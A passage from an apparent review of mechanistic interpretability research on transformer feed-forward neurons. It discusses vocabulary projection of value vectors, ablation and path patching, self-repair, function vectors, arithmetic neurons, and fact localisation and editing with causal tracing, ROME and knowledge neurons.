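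To test whether closed gates cause the shrinkage, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens while gradually removing the negative part of Swish. At the start, the next feed-forward sublayer cancelled about 34% of what the previous layer had written. By the end this was close to zero, compared with 32% in a control run that kept Swish unchanged. The modified model also predicted text worse, with a loss of 2.888 against 2.723. But small models trained from scratch had about the same loss with or without the negative part. So a model trained with these negative values comes to rely on them, though a new one can apparently learn to do without them.

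*Weakening Neurons* (2026), by Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues, studies the opposite kind of neuron, whose input and output vectors point in opposing directions. Its subtitle describes these neurons as having "outsize influence". According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the paper finds that they have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. A slightly negative gate reverses their behaviour too, so that they strengthen the direction they would otherwise weaken, as the "again" neuron does. So the class name is no more reliable than a word list unless one also knows the gate's state.

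### Keys and values that oppose each other

Models without gates show a different pattern. Oh and colleagues measured whether each value vector points with or against its key in three 405-million-parameter models that use GELU. They adjusted the keys for the activation function and normalisation to reflect how neurons respond to real text. The value vector opposed the key in 83.2% of neurons, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer whose keys and values were most strongly related, 98.5% were opposed.

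Gated and ungated models may reach a similar result in different ways. In the ungated models, active neurons counteract their input because their value vectors oppose their keys. In the gated models, the two vectors mostly agree in direction, and the counteracting effect comes from neurons with closed gates. The sign of the cosine between key and value therefore can't be compared directly across the two designs.

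Oh and colleagues also tested whether training matches keys with value vectors. They shuffled a layer's value vectors among its keys, a type of control that the 2020 agreement test lacked. The trained arrangement scored higher than every shuffled one on a measure of how closely the two sets mirror each other. In another experiment, they shuffled the value vectors partway through training. As training continued, the value vectors turned towards the ones originally paired with their new keys, while the keys hardly moved.

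This supports the part of the memory view that says a key and its value vector belong together. But when the shuffle came early enough, the model's prediction error recovered fully even though the value vectors were still far from their originals. A model can apparently work equally well with quite different contents in its individual cells.

"Retrieval" is a misleading word for what a neuron does when it weakens its own input. Suppose a ReLU neuron's key $k$ has length 1 and its value vector is $-0.5k$. If $x\cdot k$ is 2, the neuron adds $-k$ to the hidden state, which halves the component along $k$. This is closer to adjusting the strength of a signal than to retrieving a memory, because the neuron returns nothing that wasn't already in the input. Its word list would have the weakened tokens at the bottom and, at the top, whichever tokens happen to lie in the opposite direction.

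Few real neurons are this pure. The squared cosine between a neuron's key and value vectors is the share of the value vector's squared length that lies along the key. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report a median cosine of about −0.10 for GPT-2 and −0.36 for Pythia-160M, or shares of about 1% and 13%. Even at the threshold of 0.5 that Gerstner and Schütze use, the share is only 25%. The rest of the vector could still hold the kind of content the memory view describes. Oh and colleagues likewise found that 3% to 12% of a layer's neurons account for half of the relation's total squared strength. The 83.2% figure therefore measures how common opposition is, but most of those neurons are not simply volume controls.

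### Suppressed words, positions and silent neurons

Some neurons have a clear theme at the bottom of their word list rather than the top. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* calls them suppression neurons because they lower the logits of a specific set of tokens. They seem to be active when a token from that set is plausible but not certain. Projection works well for these neurons if the reader checks both ends of the list. They are mostly in the last layers, where Geva and colleagues had also found cells that strongly lower the leading token's score.

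Other neurons remove information about the current word instead of lowering the score of a future one. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers are active only on particular tokens or short phrases. Their outputs promote likely next tokens and remove information about the token that activated them. A list of the promoted tokens would not show this removal. Later work suggests that the pattern depends on the architecture. Gerstner and Schütze found that depletion in gated models is concentrated in the later layers. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found no average shrinkage in the middle layers of OPT-1.3B, so token removal by some neurons there doesn't add up to a general effect.

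The OPT study also describes positional neurons, whose activity depends mainly on a token's position in the text. Their keys do respond to a pattern, but looking for a shared topic in the texts that activate them most strongly would not reveal it. A word list might still show what such a neuron promotes, but not that position activates it.

In some layers of the study's largest model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text. One can still project such a neuron's value vector, but any theme in the resulting word list has no bearing on what the model did on that text. Checking how often each neuron is active takes one run over a dataset, and without that check a survey of word lists could count thousands of unused vectors as memories.

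### Whether these neurons are exceptions

Someone who favours the memory view could reply that most of these neurons are rare, and for entropy neurons this is probably true. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) looked for similar features in a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, and 99.6% of features fell below its threshold for alignment with the near-null space. Some of the remaining features strongly affected the model's entropy, while others had almost no effect. The output-based classes in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, including suppression neurons, cover only 1% to 5% of neurons. A researcher is therefore unlikely to pick one of these neurons at random, but might find one when selecting neurons by the length of their value vectors.

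The reply is weaker for neurons that write along the direction they read. They make up a quarter of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, though by a threshold that Gerstner and Schütze call relatively permissive. The small contributions from neurons with closed gates also add up to a substantial change in what later layers receive. A correct description of one neuron's largest contribution can still leave out this collective effect.

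The key-value formula describes all of these neurons exactly, but it describes untrained neurons just as well. If "memory" also covers vectors that set the model's confidence or weaken a signal, calling a neuron a memory gives no reason to expect its value vector to read as words. The narrower claim that a value vector holds content the model retrieves does give such a reason, but it has to be tested for each neuron.

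## Removing and replacing components to test a reading

Researchers test whether a value vector does what its word list suggests by altering its contribution while the model runs and checking how the prediction changes. They have done this with whole layers, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) and single neurons. Some readings pass the test and others fail, but the results can be misleading.

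### Ablation, patching and paths

Ablation replaces a component's output with another vector. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated text. Activation patching, as in the Eiffel Tower example, uses the component's output on a chosen prompt that usually differs from the original in one respect.

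In each case the experimenter replaces an output $z$ with another value $z'$. Let $M(z)$ stand for everything that later components compute when they receive $z$, and let $y$ be the logit of interest. In the definitions that McGrath and colleagues use, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = y(z', M(z)) - y(z, M(z)), \qquad \text{total} = y(z', M(z')) - y(z, M(z)).$$

The direct effect of changing a component is the effect when later components keep their original outputs, while the total effect includes their response to the change. In the earlier two-token example, removing the value vector with the later layer frozen lowers the logit of A by 2 and the logit of B by 1. When the later layer responds, the logit of A does not change and the logit of B falls by 3.

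Path patching measures the effect of a single route through the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 Small identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The method runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces one head's output with its output from an alternative prompt and holds every other attention head fixed. It records the resulting value at a chosen receiver, such as the final hidden state, then runs the original prompt again with only the receiver's value replaced by the recorded one. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any number of paths.

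Papers use the term "direct effect" differently, though. *Interpretability in the Wild* recomputes the feed-forward sublayers during the patched run, so its direct effects include routes through them, whereas McGrath and colleagues freeze those sublayers too.

Testing every neuron this way requires at least one run per neuron. Attribution patching takes less computation. It approximates a neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses the approximation to select neurons and then measures their actual effects by intervening on them.

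### A procedure for one value vector

These tools can be combined to check the word list of a value vector $v_i$ with coefficient $m_i$:

1. Project $v_i$ and keep both ends of the list, with the scores. Include the learned gains of any normalisation on the way to the output. For models such as Gemma 3, which also normalise the sublayer's output, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* takes the scale from the unmodified run.
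2. Project a few hundred random vectors of the same length. A vector's length doesn't affect the ranking but does affect the scores, so these vectors show how high the top scores would be by chance.
3. Run the model on texts that activate the neuron and record the size of $m_i$ and its sign, since a negative coefficient reverses the list.
4. Replace $m_i$ with its average, or with its value on another prompt, while freezing everything later, and record the change in the logits.
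5. Make the same replacement again, but let the later layers respond.
6. Repeat the measurements on unrelated prompts, including some where the listed words would be natural continuations but the neuron is inactive.

Step 4 can't contradict a correctly computed word list, because with the final scale frozen too, the change in each logit is the projection multiplied by a number. It does show the size of the effect, which may be tiny. Unfreezing the scale also reveals neurons that act through the normalisation, such as entropy neurons.

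Step 5 is the real test, and it needs its own control because any disturbance of a certain size might change the prediction. The experimenter can add to the hidden state a random vector of the same magnitude as the removed contribution and compare the results. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies this kind of control to an image-recognition model, using random disturbances that match the real ablation in size and position but are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. The comparison showed that other blocks' compensation depended on the content of the removed block, not merely on the size of the disturbance.

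Removal tests can also be circular. If someone picks a component because it projects onto the right answer, removing it will tend to lower that answer's logit whatever its role. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) addresses this in a study of attention heads that retrieve information from a long text. As a control, it ablated heads that also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but mostly from parts of the text that don't contain the relevant information. Performance stayed near normal, whereas ablating the 50 heads that the method ranked highest brought performance close to zero in most models.

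### Word lists without a matching effect

One attention head in a small model shows how projection can go wrong. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. They tracked how much of each component's output was still in the residual stream at later points. If $b$ is the component's output and $a$ is the residual stream, the share is

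$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it has gone.

For L0H2, a head in layer 0, the share stayed close to 1 through layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention sublayer in layer 2. Six of that sublayer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they typically erased about 91% of it. To test whether these six heads caused the drop by copying from L0H2's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the vectors the heads copy from. The share then stayed at 0.91.

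Direct logit attribution counts writing and erasing as separate contributions. Across positions in 30 text samples, these contributions had a correlation of −0.70, measured on the model's top two candidate tokens. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 appeared to contribute.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which L0H2 seemed to contribute to the right answer. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution assigns part of that prediction to L0H2. When they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its apparent contribution barely changed, while the contributions of four other heads with high attributions changed a lot. L0H2 favours "bottom" about as strongly when its input is unrelated, so it can't be using the information about the cupboard.

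Janiak and colleagues had chosen words that consistently align with L0H2's output, so some of this stability comes from their selection. The swap shows only that the contribution carries no information about the prompt. A constant push towards "bottom" could still affect the prediction, but it would be wrong to say that the head had computed the answer. They acknowledge that this is one head in one small model, and they recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching.

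Erasure also occurs in larger models. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers in a 7-billion-parameter model often lower the logit of the leading token, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that token is ablated. They also measured each layer's effect by both projection and ablation on 1,209 factual prompts. The two measures were poorly correlated outside the late layers, and projection gave a larger effect for most prompts and layers.

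Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide an example closer to value vectors. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. Using only the weights, they selected neurons and other directions whose word lists had a word for truth or falsity at either end. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. Some of the other directions had no effect, and others reduced the preference. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B reduced it by 2.1, compared with a total of 9.5.

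A neuron's word list can accurately describe its direct effect and still mislead a reader about its role. For example, a neuron that promotes the word "true" works against the correct verdict if it is more active on false statements. Someone who took it for a truth detector would have its role backwards.

Attribution and ablation sometimes agree. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared them for individual attention heads and found a strong correlation on its test material. How far to trust a projection therefore depends on the component and the task, so the comparison is worth running each time.

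### Effects without a readable word list

The opposite failure is a vector that strongly changes the model's behaviour but has a meaningless word list. When a prompt contains a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted this representation as a single vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding the vector to a run without examples makes the model perform the task. They found that such vectors often encode the kind of output required, but this information isn't enough to reconstruct a working vector.

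*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested how well these vectors can be read by projection. The study used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capital cities and reversing a word. To get a vector, Nadaf averaged the hidden state at the last token over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them.

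Steering counted as successful if adding the vector produced the correct answer more than 10% of the time. The logit lens counted as successful if it ranked the answer in the top ten more than 10% of the time at its best layer on unsteered prompts.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Cases where steering worked and the lens failed were more common than the opposite, which Nadaf had expected to find. (One of the study's tables counts 10 cases where only steering worked, and another counts 14.) For capital cities in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens 5.6%. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 96% and 4.7%.

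These gaps are probably exaggerated. In the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. If the steered model had answered with the capital straight away, the lens should have found it there, but on steered runs it did so at most 7.8% of the time. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the five tokens the model generated, whereas the lens had to rank the answer's first token highly straight away. A model that began with a line break or "the" before giving the answer would therefore pass the steering test and fail the lens test. But a small neural network trained as a decoder recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so at least some of the information was present in a form that the lens couldn't read.

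The projections of the function vectors themselves don't have this problem. Even where steering accuracy exceeded 90%, as for plurals and past tenses, the top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top tokens were correct answers to any example of the task, depending on the model. This makes sense if the vector specifies an operation, because an instruction to form a plural doesn't determine which plural to write. That depends on a word the later layers have yet to process. Steering for capital cities worked best around layer 5 or 6 of Llama's 32, which left many layers to process the word.

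A feed-forward value vector in an early layer could act in the same indirect way as a function vector, although the two are different kinds of vector. So an incoherent word list is not evidence that a component is unimportant.

### Arithmetic neurons

Arithmetic provides the best case for reading feed-forward neurons by projection. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-3, Pythia and GPT-J models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the neurons that affect the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and later layers were enough for the models to get most answers right.

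Nikankin and colleagues then compared what activates each neuron with what it promotes. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its value vector promotes numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, or when the result has a certain digit pattern. For each prompt, the researchers calculated each neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer. They gave a neuron a label such as "result between 150 and 180" if enough of the prompts where it contributed most fit that label. Together, this method and a version based only on activations labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation.

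Ablation supported the labels. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given label, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the prompts the label applied to, and by less on other prompts. They also used the labels to predict which neurons a prompt would need. Removing those neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose labels didn't apply.

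This is strong evidence because the labels predicted where the damage would occur. But patching had already shown that the neurons mattered before anyone looked at their word lists, so the study doesn't show that projection could have found them. Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case because each whole number up to 1,000 is a single token in Llama-3-8B, which leaves little doubt about what a neuron promotes. Even so, neurons that respond to a single operand often have value vectors that don't promote results. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons supply information to later layers.

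In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) extended the work to Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models. They identified the important neurons separately for each format and kept those shared by all three formats. Ablating the shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' preference for the right answer, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

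In another experiment, Naganna and colleagues took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Using random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share one arithmetic circuit, which fails when its neurons have the wrong activations. However, the copied activations may already contain the answer, so the experiment shows that these neurons can pass the answer to the output but doesn't show that they caused the original error.

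The labels were less stable across formats than the neurons were. On average, 31% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B got exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, though the sets usually overlapped. A label that passes an ablation test in one format may therefore need adjusting in another.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation is a fair test only if the rest of the model doesn't make up for the loss, and it often does. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, which they call the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers also suppressed the logit less, and in the middle layers the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier explanation was that models learn to cope with missing parts from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model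 was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

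Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation rather than from later components responding. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final hidden state, so the normalisation amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation changes the length most, and in one example it often raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. They recommend freezing the normalisation scale, patching individual paths, or avoiding zero ablation.

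Another part comes from neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and stop when the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The ablation correctly measures the head's net effect in the normal run. But if a backup component starts working only when the head is missing, the ablation understates what the head normally does.

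Ahmad and colleagues argue that neurons that seem to act as backups were mostly already opposing the main neurons, and that this opposition shrinks when the main neurons are disrupted. They weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that carry the verdict in steps, until it matched the opposite verdict, rather than removing those neurons. The response of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump, but for 68 of the 81 directions they tested, the response was close to a straight line. Of these 68, 52 opposed the main neurons. The Gemma neuron that lowered the preference for the correct verdict by 2.1 in normal runs raised it by up to 3.9 when they distorted the signal far enough.

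They suggest that this explains self-repair in general, whereas Rushing and Nanda doubted that it has a single cause. The evidence for linearity is good, but most of it comes from one task and from directions chosen for their word lists, so true backups may exist elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers a way to distinguish true backups from linear effects. In Pythia-410M, the backup heads contributed more after the researchers fully ablated the heads that retrieve information, but not after they removed only the direct connections from those heads. Heads that suppress copying did respond when those connections were removed.

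When testing a single value vector, it helps to report the direct and total effects side by side, try several intervention strengths, and show the spread across prompts. Listing the compensating neurons in advance is unlikely to work. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

### Activations the model never produces

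An intervention can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across methods. It's harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. This concern applies to the toxicity experiment, which held ten coefficients at a high value at every position, and to interventions along Jacobian-lens directions and edits to stored facts.

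Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such routes. They added hidden pathways to four models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every normal prompt in the experiment, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of how far an altered hidden state was from normal ones did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had worked through a hidden pathway.

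In a better test, Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later feed-forward neuron within its range on normal prompts with the same answer. If the effect disappeared, it had depended on abnormal activity in those neurons. The test worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but poorly in the larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

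In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was about 30% for one kind of intervention, where an optimiser searched for an effective direction but couldn't use the ones that normally carry the information. Replacing a coefficient with a value it takes on real text is therefore probably safer than amplifying it or optimising a direction.

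### Causes that hide one another

Even a realistic ablation can miss a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so someone who removed one rock at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

The same can happen with neurons. Suppose two neurons each write 3 along some direction, and a later component's response equals the total, capped at 3. Removing either neuron leaves the response at 3, while removing both reduces it to 0. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a clear case of this in a large language model, where contributions more often add up. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) has since found a circuit with only three connections for the task that *Interpretability in the Wild* studied, and removing any one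 connection leaves the circuit's performance essentially unchanged.

One remedy is to test both ways, by removing a component's output where it is present and adding it where it is normally absent. In the example, adding either neuron's output to a run where both are inactive raises the response from 0 to 3, which reveals both causes. But if the response needs both neurons, adding one does nothing, while removing one shows that it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the same pattern for whole circuits. Screening by gradients doesn't solve the problem, because *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that when such methods test by removal, they miss every cause that has a sufficient alternative.

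Even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not affect C. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and so survives, but the boulder doesn't cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, a value vector could strongly affect a later neuron that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no total effect because it also triggers something that cancels the change. Measuring each link separately can miss this cancellation, so the vector's effect on the output has to be measured directly.

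Removing several components at once is the other remedy, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. Mueller suggests searching step by step and using more varied prompts, since components that usually act together may act separately on some of them. Word lists could help by suggesting which neurons to group. In the arithmetic study, switching off one type of neuron left about two-thirds of the affected answers correct because other types still promoted them. When Nikankin and colleagues removed 25 neurons per layer from all the types that applied to a prompt, Pythia-6.9B's accuracy fell almost to zero.

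## Whether facts are stored where the memory view says

Calling a feed-forward sublayer a memory can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the sublayer has key-value form, which follows from its algebra. A stronger claim is that its weights store associations, such as the one between the Space Needle and Seattle. The strongest is that a few identifiable cells hold each association, which someone could then find and read or rewrite. A word list for a single value vector could reveal a stored fact only if the strongest claim is true. Experiments on factual recall support storage in the weights fairly well, but give little support for storage in a few cells.

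### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, recalls facts. The first run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The second adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one hidden state to its value from the first run, to measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

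Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. In another test, the researchers restored hidden states in the lowest layers but held later feed-forward outputs at their noisy values, and the restoration no longer helped. They concluded that middle feed-forward sublayers recall facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

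To test this, they rewrote facts in the weights using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Let $W$ be the sublayer's second weight matrix, written so that it turns a column $m$ of coefficients into the output $Wm$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory whose keys are whole vectors of coefficients. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes as its key $k_*$ the average coefficient vector at the end of the name, over several contexts. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

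$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ is a matrix that records which coefficients tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other coefficient vector $m$, the output changes by

$$(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top m}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

which is small if $m$ has little in common with $k_*$.

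Suppose a subject gives two cells a coefficient of 1 each, and $C$ is the identity matrix. The edit then adds half of the required change to each cell's value vector. A different subject that activates only one of the two cells will accidentally get half of the change. In GPT-2 XL, the edit can alter all 6,400 value vectors in a layer, each by a different amount but along the same line, so a successful edit is not evidence that a few cells held the old fact. Meng and colleagues point out that their memory differs from the per-neuron one that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2020.

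They tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements that they compiled, and compared it with fine-tuning one layer on the new statement.

| Test on 7,500 false facts | Unedited GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than the true one | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, on rephrased prompts | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| True answer still more probable for similar subjects | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

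ROME's edits generalised best around layer 18 at the subject's last token, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores its facts.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

That agreement is between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 28-layer GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, at each of nine layers, the study measured how much tracing restored the lost probability and how much a ROME edit there raised the probability of a false answer.

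At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, such as performance on rephrased prompts. They also tried four editing methods on five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so the ceiling mattered less, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

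Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its multi-layer successor MEMIT edit, but edits within that range worked anyway. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. For example, if layers 16 to 20 add 3 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit in layer 6 that ends up adding 10 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer and leave the old association in place.

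So a successful edit doesn't show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer. The mismatch doesn't show that tracing was wrong, either. Hase and colleagues think that tracing does reveal where hidden states carry a fact, and that the best place to intervene is a separate question. But a hidden state that carries a fact may have received it from the weights of an earlier layer, so the fact may not be stored where tracing finds it. Tracing also restores several adjacent layers at once, five in this study, so it locates the fact even less precisely.

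The editing formula doesn't depend on any special property of feed-forward sublayers either. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear map can act as an associative memory, and applies ROME to several linear maps in Mamba, an architecture without attention or separate feed-forward sublayers. Researchers still use tracing to pick a layer, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) does for a two-layer model trained on artificial facts. Edits are easier to locate than the original facts. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), researchers can identify the edited layer from the rank-one form of a ROME edit, and the relation from the changed weights. But this locates only the inserted fact and doesn't show where the original is stored.

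### Whether a few neurons hold a fact

Dai and colleagues made the most specific storage claim in 2022, when they argued that two to five "knowledge neurons" express a given fact. They score neuron $i$ by

$$\alpha_i = \bar m_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma\,\bar m_i)}{\partial m_i}\,d\gamma,$$

where $\bar m_i$ is the neuron's normal coefficient and $P$ is the probability of the right answer as a function of that coefficient. The integral adds up the effect of raising the coefficient from zero to its normal value, so the score equals the drop in probability from switching the neuron off.

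Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, repeated this search on grammar. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most prompts and adjusted the threshold until two to five remained, so the small number is partly a product of the method.

The prompts included sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". In BERT, the search selected the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". It selected a second neuron for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, such as "several", as well as "scattered", which usually but not always goes with plural nouns. The search localised grammar about as sharply as facts, and to the same upper layers.

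Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The grammar result alone doesn't settle this, because a memory could store grammatical associations as well as factual ones. The patterns that Geva and colleagues labelled in 2020 also weren't limited to facts.

The small effects are a bigger problem for the thesis. Switching off the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. For facts, editing the selected neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. If a handful of neurons held a fact, editing them should usually change the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues report in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* that strengthening recall through such neurons improves reasoning.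 But amplifying a neuron that contributes to an answer could help even if most of the fact were stored elsewhere.

Niu and colleagues also examined what ROME changes. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In their larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the edited prompts but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms.

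We would expect an associative memory to fail in this way if its keys depended on wording. ROME's key is the coefficient vector for "toothache", and "tooth pain" produces a different one. Meng and colleagues had already noted that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. These failures are a good reason not to call the edited content knowledge, if knowledge must survive rephrasing, but they are weaker evidence that the weights don't store associations.

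### From a name to an answer

If a few neurons don't hold the fact, the model must assemble the answer from more parts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They propose three steps. Early feed-forward sublayers add many facts about the subject to the hidden state at the end of its name. Information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the end of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's hidden state.

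Some of the evidence doesn't involve reading vectors as words. In one experiment, stopping the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

The evidence for enrichment relies on vocabulary projection. Geva and colleagues projected the subject's hidden state and measured what share of its top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward sublayers cut it by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. They also measured extraction by projection. At the end of the prompt, the model's answer was the top token in at least one attention sublayer's output for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward sublayers.

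They acknowledge that projection is only an approximation, especially in early layers, but doubt that this explains the whole rise. Switching off ten sublayers also changes the hidden state a lot, so some of the 88% drop may have occurred because projection read the altered state badly, not because the facts were missing. Using these figures to defend word lists would also be circular, because the figures are valid only if projection is reliable.

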